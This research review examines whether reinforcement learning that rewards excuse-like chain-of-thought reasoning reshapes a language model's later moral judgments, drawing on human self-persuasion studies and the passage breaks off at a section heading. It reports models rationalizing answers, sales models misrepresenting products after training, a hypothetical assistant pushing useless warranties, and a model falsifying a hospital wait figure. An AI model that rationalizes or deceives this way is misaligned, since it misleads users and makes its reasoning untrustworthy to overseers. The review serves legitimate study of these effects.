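# Whether rewarded rationalizations reshape a language model's later moral judgments

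## What exactly is the question, and what would count as a yes?

Companies train language models partly by scoring their answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Current models usually write out an argument before they answer. Sometimes the rewarded answer is questionable and the argument is an excuse for it, so training strengthens both. Does a model trained this way come to judge right and wrong differently in cases unrelated to its training? Psychologists call a similar effect in people self-persuasion, in which arguing for a position changes a person's own attitude. A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no experiment that tests the effect directly in language models, but related work offers a good deal of partial evidence. Interpreting that evidence requires some understanding of how training works, what makes an argument an excuse, and what different lessons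 a model could learn from a rewarded excuse.

### How a reward reaches the reasoning

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. To write, a program picks a fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first "pre-train" the network on a large collection of books, web pages and code, adjusting the numbers until it predicts well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the network at this stage to an author who can write many characters, because predicting what a person will write next requires some model of that person.

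A second phase, post-training, turns this general-purpose text generator into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own responses, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Most leading models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. In training, the score often depends on the answer alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a simple version for mathematics, coding and logic problems. The model received one reward for a correct result, which a fixed rule can check, and another for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. The model's responses still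 grew longer during training, presumably because longer reasoning more often led to a correct answer.

This happens because the algorithm treats the reasoning and the answer as one string of text. When the string ends in a rewarded answer, the algorithm makes the whole string more likely, including sentences that didn't help. Over many samples, reasoning that tends to come before rewarded answers becomes more common, whether it is useful or an excuse. Developers can shield the chain of thought from the direct effect of the reward, a technique called masking, but they have to choose to do so.

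### Telling an excuse from a reason

A rationalization is an argument produced to support an answer that was favoured for some other reason. A bad answer that follows an argument isn't always a rationalization, since it may be an honest mistake. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) add that the other reason must be poor evidence for the conclusion and must bias the search for arguments. In their example, a newspaper seller owes Dana a $1 bill in change but gives her a $20 bill. She notices and walks off with it, thinking that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling papers, that some of his papers were wet last week, and that everybody does it. If she had seen a stranger keep the same bill, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

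Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests. The first is whether Dana would have kept her conclusion without these particular arguments. The second is whether she would have found the arguments good enough if she had not wanted to keep the money. A practical way to run the second test is to reverse the argument and see whether the same person accepts it when it supports the unwelcome conclusion. They treat the results only as symptoms of rationalization, because a person with a strong wish can still find a sound argument. They also require a minimum of sincerity, so a deliberate lie does not count as a rationalization.

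*The motivated use of moral principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) tested whether a victim's race affects which moral principles people endorse. In a preliminary survey, 87 percent of 238 students said that a victim's race should make no difference to whether harming him for a greater good is acceptable. Another 88 students then read about someone who throws a man in front of a trolley to save a hundred musicians. For half of them, the victim was Chip Ellsworth III and the musicians were the Harlem Jazz Orchestra; for the others, he was Tyrone Payton and they were the New York Philharmonic. Liberal students were more willing to endorse sacrificing one person to save many when the victim was Chip. In a later study, conservatives accepted unintended civilian deaths more readily when the civilians were Iraqi than when they were American.

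When liberal participants saw both versions of a scenario in turn, the bias shaped their first judgment, and they then judged the second case consistently with the first. So a principle they had picked for a poor reason also shaped their next judgment, though the second case came immediately after the first and was nearly identical.

It is easy to test a language model by reversing a question. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) put 4,834 pairs of opposite questions to a range of models. When asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned from the hemispheres and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and again answered no. The share of pairs with this kind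 of contradiction ranged from 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini. These models are now old, and the questions were factual rather than moral. Arcuschin and colleagues also concede that different wording may have led the models to recall different facts. But they could partly predict a model's lean toward yes or no from its internal state before it produced any reasoning, which suggests that the argument often came after the answer.

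A model "favours" an answer if it has this kind of lean toward it, whether or not the model wants anything. An excuse also doesn't have to conceal anything. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) define motivated reasoning as working toward a desired outcome, for instance by stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it. They point out that a chain of thought can be a fully accurate record of how a model reached its answer and still be motivated.

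### The needless warranty

Suppose a retailer uses a language model as a sales assistant and trains it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for every sale. A customer buying a kettle is confused about the extended warranty, which covers nothing that the manufacturer doesn't already cover. In its chain of thought, the assistant writes that the customer is an adult who can decide for themselves, and that it isn't a seller's place to talk them out of a purchase. It recommends the warranty, and the customer buys it. This happens thousands of times, and each time the algorithm reinforces the whole response, including the reasoning.

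To test whether the argument is an excuse, we can apply it to a customer who says no. If adults may decide for themselves, the assistant should then drop the subject. If it keeps pressing, respect for the customer's choice did not produce the recommendation.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran something close to the first half of this story. They had two small open models write competing sales pitches for electronics, let twenty simulated customers choose, and kept the winning pitch "along with its associated reasoning steps" as training material. On new products, the share of pitches that misrepresented the goods rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent for the Qwen model and from 2.28 to 2.41 percent for the Llama model. Both increases are small, and the larger one did not come with the larger gain in sales. Qwen did about as well as its untrained version, while Llama won about six points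 more than an even share. El and Zou did not test the second half of the story, which would require asking the trained models moral questions outside the task.

Suppose someone later asks the retailer's model whether a doctor may leave out a side effect when describing a drug to a patient. Someone else asks whether it is wrong for a group of boys to torment a stray dog for fun. The model's answers depend on what it learned from the warranties, and there are at least four possibilities.

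The model may have learned a **local habit** of repeating the excuse only in cases like those it trained on. It would then write that adults may decide for themselves when asked about warranties, and perhaps other add-ons at a checkout, but would respond as before in other cases.

The model may have learned a **habit of justifying** whatever answer it leans toward, on any subject. If so, it has become better at building a one-sided argument for either answer, and the content of the excuse hardly matters.

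Under an **adopted principle**, the model applies the moral premise of the excuse to new cases. It now treats "adults may decide for themselves" as a reason in its own right, but only in cases the premise covers. The premise would therefore apply to a patient, who is an adult and could have asked, but not to a dog.

The last possibility is a **changed character**, in which the model acts as the kind of agent that would have done what was rewarded. This follows from the account of Marks and colleagues, who predict that training on a response to a certain input makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response. Someone who sells a confused man a useless warranty probably cares little about other people, and may be careless about patients and dogs as well. The best-known effect that this account is meant to explain is emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves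 broadly after training on misconduct in one narrow area.

| Lesson | Doctor who leaves out a side effect | Boys who torment a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Local habit | Same verdict as before training | Same verdict |
| Habit of justifying | Whatever verdict the model already leaned toward, with a more one-sided argument | Still wrong, with a more one-sided argument |
| Adopted principle | More lenient, because the patient is an adult; no leniency if the patient is a small child | Same verdict |
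| Changed character | More lenient, whoever the patient is | More lenient, or indifferent |

A lenient verdict on the doctor case fits an adopted principle and a changed character equally well, and it even fits a habit of justifying if the wording of the question tilts the model toward leniency. Most of the evidence for telling these explanations apart therefore comes from the dog and small child cases. The premise that adults should decide for themselves can also lead to a stricter verdict on the doctor. Someone who sincerely believes it could well conclude that the doctor must mention the side effect, because a patient who has not heard of it cannot decide whether to accept it. In the warranty reasoning, the premise serves as permission to let people make mistakes, and the table assumes that the model adopts it in that form. A model that adopted the sincere believer's version would become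 stricter with doctors. That would also be an adopted principle, so an experimenter has to write down the expected direction before looking at the results.

Only the adopted principle is strictly self-persuasion, because it is the only case in which the argument's content changes the later verdict. Any set of excuses could have produced a habit of justifying. The sales alone could have changed the model's character, although an excuse may also indicate what sort of character would offer it. A convincing yes would therefore require comparing two models that received the same rewards for the same sales, one with the excuse in its reasoning and one without. If the first judged adult patients' doctors more leniently than the second did, but judged the boys just as harshly, the excuse would have caused the leniency.

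### What counts as a later moral judgment

"Judgment" can mean several measurable things. The most direct is a verdict, where the model says whether an act is right, wrong or permissible in a dilemma it has not seen before. Researchers can also ask the model for its general principles, have it rate how other people behaved, or put it in a situation and observe what it does. The last two can diverge widely even in one person, as with Dana at the newsstand, who keeps the money but would have condemned a stranger for keeping it.

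Models show the same gap between moral judgment and action. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separately measures the norm ("Is it right to report?") and the model's own decision ("Do you report?") for the same scenario. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared judgment and action in 248 scenarios. In one, a clerk has to enter a hospital's average emergency-room wait, which is thirty-eight minutes. A bonus that pays for three jobs, including the clerk's, depends on a figure below thirty. Asked as an observer, the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that the clerk should enter the true figure. Placed in the clerk's position, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed screening, it acted against its own judgment about one time in five.

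Part of that gap may come from the format, since the model reasoned before judging but had to choose its action by answering with a single letter. When Reblitz-Richardson let it think about the stakes first, its choices moved back toward its verdicts. The gap also depends on post-training. Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 showed it, but Tulu 3, which another laboratory built from the same pre-trained network, did not. Fine-tuning can evidently affect whether a model acts on its verdicts, so a change in conduct after the warranty training would not by itself show that the model's moral views had changed.

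Stated reasons are also only a loose guide to actions. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded models' moral explanations on a scale of developmental stages and compared them with the actions the models chose. The two mostly corresponded, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some models argued at the highest stages and chose actions typical of lower ones. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) collects evidence of a similar gap in people, including several studies in which professional ethicists acted no more ethically than comparison groups. For the warranty question, verdicts on new cases and ratings of other people's conduct are the core evidence, and stated principles help to show which premise the model is using. Actions matter most for safety, but they can be read as moral judgments only alongside a verdict.

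### The nearest experiment

In the closest study, *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a model for its own moral arguments and then tested its judgment on new material. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and had Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, argue each one from five ethical standpoints, including Kant's ethics and utilitarianism. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, compared them in pairs, and received more reward for those it ranked as better argued.

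The model's manner changed a great deal after training. It used "must" and "should" much more often, and "because" and "even if" less. Swapping the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas from a separate test reversed its verdict 14.3 percent of the time before training and 6.6 percent afterwards. Its judgment did not improve. It accepted a user's slanted framing of a personal conflict slightly more often (7.5 percent of posts, up from 5.2) and picked the right moral of a fable slightly less often (53.4 percent, down from 56.5). De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call the change "a register, not an ethical doctrine", and Kantian vocabulary became rarer in the answers meant to argue like Kant.

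In the terms of the warranty example, this looks more like a habit of justifying than an adopted principle. But the experiment gave the models little chance to adopt a principle. It rewarded good arguments and involved no questionable act to excuse, and because every dilemma came with five rival standpoints, no single premise was consistently rewarded. The retailer's model, by contrast, encounters the same premise on the same side in every sale. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that their method could produce persuasive rationalizations for a verdict fixed in advance, and they have not released the trained models.

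## Does arguing for a position change people's own views?

Psychologists have studied self-persuasion for some seventy years. In two early studies, Janis and King (1954) and King and Janis (1956) had people improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with. The speakers' private opinions moved toward the view they had argued for, and moved further than those of people who only listened or read a prepared text aloud. Janis and King thought the speakers had convinced themselves by thinking up and rehearsing arguments. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) considered the evidence for that explanation inconclusive and tested a different one in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*.

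### One dollar or twenty

Seventy-one male students at Stanford spent an hour on deliberately dull work. For the first half hour they put spools on a tray, emptied it and filled it again. For the second they turned 48 square pegs, a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some students that his usual helper couldn't come, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. A control group told no lie. Afterwards an interviewer, who didn't know which group a student was in, asked how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to +5.

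The control group averaged −0.45 and the students paid $20 averaged −0.05, which is not a significant difference. The students paid $1 averaged +1.35, so the smaller payment had changed opinions more.

Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it unpleasant to hold thoughts that conflict and will change one of them to relieve the discomfort. A student knows that the tasks were dull and that he called them fun. He can't take back the lie, but he can decide that the tasks weren't so bad. Festinger and Carlsmith suggest that the pressure to do so depends on D / (D + C), where D is the total weight of the thoughts that conflict with the lie and C is the total weight of those that fit with it. Knowing that he was paid $20 adds to C, which lowers the ratio. If D is 3, for example, raising C from 1 to 9 lowers it from 0.75 to 0.25.

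They also checked whether the students paid $1 had argued harder. Two raters scored secret recordings of the conversations, and the students paid $20 scored slightly higher on every measure, including persuasiveness. That counts against Janis and King's explanation of the difference between the groups, but arguing could still have some effect of its own.

The analysis included only 20 students per group. Festinger and Carlsmith had excluded 11 others, including students who refused the money, grew suspicious or told the next participant the truth. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group. Students who resisted lying were probably the least likely to come to believe the lie, so excluding them may have inflated the result.

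### What does the persuading?

In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem offered an explanation that doesn't depend on discomfort. According to his self-perception theory, people often infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as an onlooker would. An onlooker who hears a man praise a task for $1 will suppose that he liked it. If the man was paid $20, his praise is weak evidence of his opinion. Bem therefore expects the same ratings as Festinger. Several psychologists tried to design an experiment to distinguish the two theories, but Greenwald argued in *Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories* (1975) that each could account for the results that supposedly favoured the other.

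Both theories start from the act of having said something. The arguments themselves could also persuade people, and an earlier experiment by the same psychologist suggests that they do to some extent. In Greenwald (1969), *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, 50 students learned that they would have to write in favour of either a general or a specialized college education. They first judged whether ten arguments were valid, and then gave their own opinion on a scale from 0 to 20, where 20 most favours specialization. Students assigned to defend specialization averaged 12.0, and those assigned to defend general education averaged 9.4. The assignment had changed how students weighed the arguments before they had written anything they could feel uneasy about or infer their views from.

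Students who expected to argue against their own view accepted about as many arguments from one side as from the other. Those who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments for it and rejected the rest. Making an excuse is more like defending one's own view, since an excuse supports an answer the speaker already favours. Nearly all the classic experiments study people arguing against their own view, because a change of mind is easier to see when people start out disagreeing with the position they argue for.

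For the retailer's sales assistant, self-perception would correspond to a changed character, and persuasion by the arguments themselves to an adopted principle.

### The 2024 replication

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. They asked students to write an essay in favour of an unpopular policy, reminding some that they could refuse and telling the others to write it. Students who could have refused have less of an excuse for the essay, so dissonance theory predicts that their attitudes will change more. Many small experiments found this effect. The largest test by far, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), involved 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries.

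In most laboratories the policy was a rise in tuition fees. Students had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs in favour of it, and believed a university committee would read them. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the committee to look into. Most students had given their opinion of the policy in a survey at least a week earlier. The opinions in the table run from 1 (strongly against) to 9 (strongly in favour).

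| Group | Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | Opinion afterwards | Change since the first survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay for the policy, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Essay for the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Neutral essay, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Free choice made no difference to later opinions. The effect was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. The 1983 experiment on which Vaidis and colleagues based their design had reported an effect of 2.40, with ten people per group. Students who argued for the policy ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than those who wrote the neutral essay, or 0.31 when measured as change since the first survey. That is about half a point on the nine-point scale, and the average essay writer still firmly opposed the policy.

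The replication doesn't settle why writing the essay changed students' opinions. Students who wrote for the policy felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than the neutral group. This fits dissonance theory, and self-perception theory doesn't predict it. But the students who felt worst changed their opinions least, the opposite of what we would expect if they were changing their minds to relieve their discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues accept that the students may simply have persuaded themselves by spending several minutes on reasons for the policy.

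Several psychologists objected that the choice manipulation had been too weak, because students who were told to write still felt moderately free. In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, and found that only essay writers who felt very free had moved toward the position they argued for. In the replication team's reply, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) point out that this is a correlation. A student who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel pushed into writing and resist changing their mind. Dissonance theory also doesn't explain why, in the neutral group, students who felt freer became less favourable to the policy.

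Sleegers and colleagues tested only one method of studying dissonance theory, so they don't claim to have refuted it, but they doubt the earlier evidence from that method. None of the earlier experiments they list was preregistered, meaning that the researchers hadn't publicly fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and most had fewer than 25 people per group. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the small effect of writing the essay than for the effect of choosing to write it.

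### Debaters on random sides

Competitive debaters have much more reason to argue well than students writing for five minutes, and tournament organizers assign their sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. In each round, the debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for fifteen minutes, filled in a survey and then debated for an hour.

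One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. In the survey, debaters estimated how likely it was that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area, Europe's zone without border checks. They also estimated how likely the motion's supporters were to win most of the debates in other rooms, and divided money between a neutral charity and one that campaigns for free movement. Accurate estimates improved a debater's chance of a cash prize, so debaters had a reason to report what they really believed.

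After fifteen minutes of preparation, the two sides differed by about 7 percentage points in their factual beliefs, always in the direction that helped their case, and by about 6 points in their confidence in the motion. These gaps are roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, similar to the essay effect in the replication. The average effect in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed was nearly five times as large. An hour of hearing the other side narrowed the factual gap to about 5 points but widened the confidence gap to about 8. At the two online tournaments, some debaters could win €50 for accuracy instead of €5. The larger prize had no detectable effect on the factual bias, and the reduction in the confidence bias could be due to chance.

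Neither of the older theories explains these results well. Everyone knew that the sides were assigned at random, so debaters could learn nothing about their own convictions from the side they were on, and had little reason to feel like hypocrites. The bias also appeared before anyone had spoken. Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of it to the debaters' preparation, in which they looked mainly for arguments for their own side and then failed to correct for that one-sided search. A language model could make the same mistake without any discomfort or self-image.

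Of the three measures, donations are the closest to a moral attitude, and they moved least. Before the debate, the difference was not statistically significant, at about a tenth of a step on a nine-step scale. It grew to about a quarter of a step afterwards. Some online debaters may have rushed this question, which came last and was the most complicated.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

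In all these experiments, participants know that someone asked them to argue, but people usually make excuses without being assigned a position. To study this, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (*Lifting the Veil of Morality*, 2012) gave people a paper survey of moral opinions. As the participants turned the pages, a hidden strip of paper changed two of the statements they had rated into their opposites while leaving the ratings in place. The researchers then asked them to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of the two reversals, a failure called choice blindness, and many argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had given minutes earlier.

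*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people's attitudes change when they argue for answers they did not give. The researchers covertly reversed some of the participants' answers about political issues. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while the other also had to give reasons for them. Participants corrected about half of the reversals. Both groups' attitudes then shifted toward the altered answers, and the shift lasted at least a week, but it was considerably larger in the group that had given reasons. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 found the same.

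This comes close to comparing two models that make the same sales, one with an excuse and one without. Both groups had the same false evidence about what they thought, so if they had only inferred their views from it, as an onlooker would, their views would have shifted about equally. Making up reasons increased the shift. The content of the arguments may have caused this, or people may just have thought longer about the altered answer, and the comparison can't separate the two.

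### How a habit could become a value

In *Rationalization Is Rational*, Fiery Cushman (2020) argues that rationalization is useful, though most psychologists treat it as an error or a defence. Much human behaviour comes from habit, instinct and social norms, which can contain good information in a form that deliberate reasoning can't use. For example, someone may always avoid a certain street because of unpleasant experiences they no longer remember. If they ask themselves why and conclude that the street is dangerous, they have invented a reason that never guided their behaviour. But the belief may well be true, and they can now use it to warn a friend or plan a different journey. In Cushman's account, people work out which beliefs and desires would have made their behaviour rational and then adopt them, so they can end up with new values as well as new beliefs.

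This is the most direct theoretical argument that people can adopt a rationalization as a principle. Reward produces a habit, the person makes up a reason for it, and the reason then guides decisions in situations where the habit never applied. Whether that is good depends on where the habit came from. Someone who avoids a street after bad experiences there has evidence that it is dangerous. A seller whose habit comes from warranty sales has evidence about what customers buy, but none about whether adults should be left to make their own mistakes, even if the seller concludes that they should.

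Cushman's critics mostly accept that people adopt their rationalizations, but dispute why they do. Quilty-Dunn (2020), in *Rationalization Is Irrational and Self-Serving, but Useful*, argues that reducing dissonance protects people from evidence that they are incompetent or immoral, which helps keep them motivated. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization May Improve Predictability Rather Than Accuracy*, reply that rationalization can help people by making their beliefs less accurate, and that its main benefit may be to make them predictable partners. If people adopt their rationalizations to protect a self-image or to look reliable to others, a language model without those needs might produce the same rationalizations and never adopt them.

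### Does the change spread to other subjects?

The retailer's model would have to apply a premise about warranties to medicine. Experiments on people seldom measure effects on topics so far from the one argued. All four attitude questions in the 2024 replication concern the policy in the essay, and the questions in the debaters' surveys are closely related to the motion. Strandberg and colleagues asked about the same political issues again. Festinger and Carlsmith did include a question on which they expected no effect, about how much the students had learned from the tasks, to show that the change was specific to the lie. The three groups answered it almost identically.

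In *Generalization of Dissonance Reduction*, Leippe and Eisenstadt (1994) had white students write in favour of giving Black students more scholarship money at white students' expense. The writers became more favourable to the policy, and in some conditions they also reported more favourable attitudes toward Black people in general. This second change went beyond the policy but was still on the same subject. The three experiments averaged between 13 and 34 people per condition, and they belong to a line of research whose central effect failed to replicate in 2024.

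There is also some evidence that a biased verdict can alter a general principle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and others pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected their verdicts, and it affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the doctrine that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. The philosophers apparently adjusted the principle to fit verdicts that depended partly on the order of the dilemmas. The experiment didn't test whether they then applied the adjusted principle to unrelated cases.

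### Payment and reward

A larger reward seems to have opposite effects in the human experiments and in reinforcement learning. Students paid $20 changed their opinions less than students paid $1, whereas in reinforcement learning a larger reward normally produces a larger change. A common form of the algorithm subtracts the average reward for similar attempts from a response's reward, and uses the difference to set how strongly it pushes the network toward that response. If a sale earns 1 point and half of all attempts succeed, the average is 0.5 and each sale counts for 0.5. If a sale earns 20 points, the average is 10 and each sale counts for 10. Some systems then rescale the scores so that only the relative differences matter, but a response that outscores the others by more is still reinforced more strongly.

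Payment affected what people believed, whereas reward affects what the model is likely to write, so the two effects are compatible. Festinger and Carlsmith describe an experiment by Kelman (1953) that found both effects. Kelman offered people rewards for making a statement they disagreed with. The larger reward got more people to make the statement but produced less change of opinion. Different people complied at each reward level, so the groups weren't strictly comparable, but the result shows how a reward can make a statement more common while giving the speaker a reason not to believe it.

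A student paid $20 to lie knows about the money while he is talking, and can tell himself that he lied for the $20. The model's reward arrives after the response is finished and usually doesn't appear in the text the model reads, so it can't serve as an explanation for the sale. But if the retailer's instructions order the assistant to push warranties, that order explains the sale much as the $20 explains the lie. The $1 and $20 experiment therefore gives no reason to expect small rewards to change a model's moral views more than large ones. It suggests that a model might change less if its prompt gave it an obvious outside reason for what it did.

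Self-perception theory fits language models better than dissonance theory does. Dissonance theory requires a prior belief and some discomfort at contradicting it, and it is unclear whether a language model has anything like that discomfort. Self-perception theory requires only an inference from conduct to character, as in Marks and colleagues' account of training. Bem's onlooker also ignores well-paid praise, so his theory makes the same prediction about an outside reason in the prompt. Cushman's account better fits the role of reward size in reinforcement learning, because a larger reward should produce a stronger habit and so more behaviour to explain.

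Even this comparison is loose. A person remembers telling the lie and can draw conclusions from it. When someone later asks the retailer's model about the doctor, the model has no record of the old sales conversations, only the numbers in its network that training changed. If anything like self-perception occurred, it was during training, when the algorithm strengthened whatever in the network made those responses likely. A model is in a position much more like the students' when its own essay is still in its context, as in an experiment that psychologists ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

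## Does a model's own argument change its later answers in the same conversation?

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, gave GPT-4o a task much like one psychologists give to students. They asked it to write about 600 words arguing that Vladimir Putin is either a good or a bad leader, and then to rate him. Its ratings moved toward the side it had argued.

### Essays about Putin

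The first study consisted of 150 separate chats with GPT-4o. In 100 of them, the researchers asked for an essay about Putin and told the model it could freely choose which side to take, but that they already had some essays on one side and needed more on the other. They requested more favourable essays in 50 of these chats and more hostile ones in the other 50. In the remaining 50 chats, the model wrote about the normal distribution, a topic in statistics. The researchers then announced an unrelated task and told the model not to base its answers on the earlier one. It rated Putin from 1 to 7 on his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. The researchers asked each question in its own copy of the chat so that one rating couldn't influence another.

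Lehr and colleagues combined the four ratings and expressed them in standard deviations from the average of all chats. GPT-4o averaged +1.04 after a favourable essay, 0.00 after the statistics essay and −1.03 after a hostile one. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, the favourable and hostile essays led to ratings 1.5 points apart for leadership and 2 points apart for Putin's effect on Russia. Essays about Xi Jinping of China and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi of Egypt gave similar results.

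Standard deviations exaggerate how much larger these effects are than those in people, a contrast that Lehr and colleagues stress. In an experiment on students, the standard deviation reflects how much people differ from one another, while here it reflects how much one model's answers vary from chat to chat, which is probably a lot less. Measured in standard deviations, the favourable essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings about eight times as much as the tuition essay shifted students' ratings in the 2024 replication, but in points on the rating scale the shift was closer to twice as large.

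The second study, with 900 chats, tested whether choice mattered. Half of the prompts offered a choice as before, and the other half gave an order, such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

| Essay | Rating when ordered to write it | Rating when told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

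Writing an assigned essay moved the rating up by 0.95 or down by 0.81 compared with writing the statistics essay. Offering a choice added a little under 0.3 in each direction, so about three quarters of the full shift occurred without a choice. Lehr and colleagues also had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays for quality and for how favourable they were to Putin, and found that differences between the essays did not account for the effect of choice.

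In *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* (Dolan, 2025), Lehr says this result astonished him. He had expected positive text to lead to more positive text, but saw no reason why an apparent choice should matter. His team concluded that GPT-4o has "some functional analog" of a human sense of self, though they say this doesn't imply consciousness.

The result also fits Bem's self-perception theory, since an order to praise Putin is an outside reason for the praise, like the $20 payment. But the prompts also differed in ways other than choice. The choice version mentioned essays that the researchers already had, while the no-choice version contained "I insist". This wording was still in GPT-4o's context when it rated Putin, and either difference could have affected the rating.

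The students in the 2024 replication didn't show the effect of choice, so it is also odd to call the effect humanlike. GPT-4o fit the textbook account of human behavior better than the students did. It may have learned the pattern from decades of writing about dissonance experiments, whose wording the prompts followed closely.

### Whose essay is it?

A model's context window is the text it can use when producing its next words, which in a chat normally includes everything the user and the model have written so far. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, point out that any effect of an earlier essay on a later rating must work through this text. Small changes in formatting or wording can alter a model's answers drastically, and nobody explains those changes by a sense of self. They see no evidence that the wording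 about choice affects answers any differently.

They also repeated the first study three times, adding a condition in which the user supplied a finished essay. They ran it first on the ChatGPT website, then through OpenAI's API, and finally with the whole exchange pasted into a single message that labelled who had written each part. GPT-4o's ratings shifted toward the essay's position every time, whether or not GPT-4o had written the essay.

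In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer that they never claimed more than mimicry, and they offer new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. Cummins and colleagues show that an essay can shift the ratings without the model having argued for anything, so the first study is not good evidence of self-persuasion. The dispute is mainly about the second study, which compared choice with orders. Cummins and colleagues did not rerun that comparison, and their point about arbitrary wording is a good reason to doubt the result but doesn't refute it. However, Lehr and colleagues used only one wording for each condition. To show that choice itself matters, they would need to get the same effect from many differently worded offers and orders.

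Authorship can make a difference to a model, although Cummins and colleagues suggest otherwise. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with an answer the model had not favoured, attributed to different sources. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted answer in 91 percent of trials when the prompt called it the model's own previous answer, compared with 44 percent when the prompt attributed it to the user and 17 percent when it was attributed to another AI. In a smaller test, removing the word "your" from "Note that your previous answer was" cut GPT-4o's rate from 81 to 13 percent. The large effect of that one-word change also illustrates the critics' point about wording.

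Nobody appears to have repeated the Putin study on newer models, and Wang and Koch's experiment is the closest substitute. The newer models in their sample were much harder to influence. GPT-5.4 adopted a planted answer presented as its own earlier answer in 12 percent of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19 percent and Qwen-3.7-Max in 42 percent. For GPT-5.4, attributing the answer to another AI instead lowered the rate by only 5 percentage points. The planted answers included no reasons, so the experiment measures how much a model is influenced by what it appears to have said, which is closer to self-perception than to persuasion by arguments.

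In another experiment, Wang and Koch did give the models arguments for positions at different distances from their own. The models moved 30 to 50 percent of the way toward positions at most two steps away, but only 7 to 24 percent of the way toward those four or more steps away. An excuse usually supports an answer the model already leans toward, so it falls in the range where these models moved the largest share of the way.

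Newer models can still change their answers a good deal over a longer exchange. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and questions about whether to help with risky requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 55 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 25 percent. Each model both wrote arguments and read its opponent's, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of writing from those of reading.

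The effect doesn't appear in every setting. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes classic dissonance experiments run on simulated people built on language models. The simulated people changed their attitudes when their decision-making had a psychological theory, such as Festinger's or Bem's, built into it. A minimal version without such a theory showed no change in any condition.

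### Excuses that make a request seem less harmful

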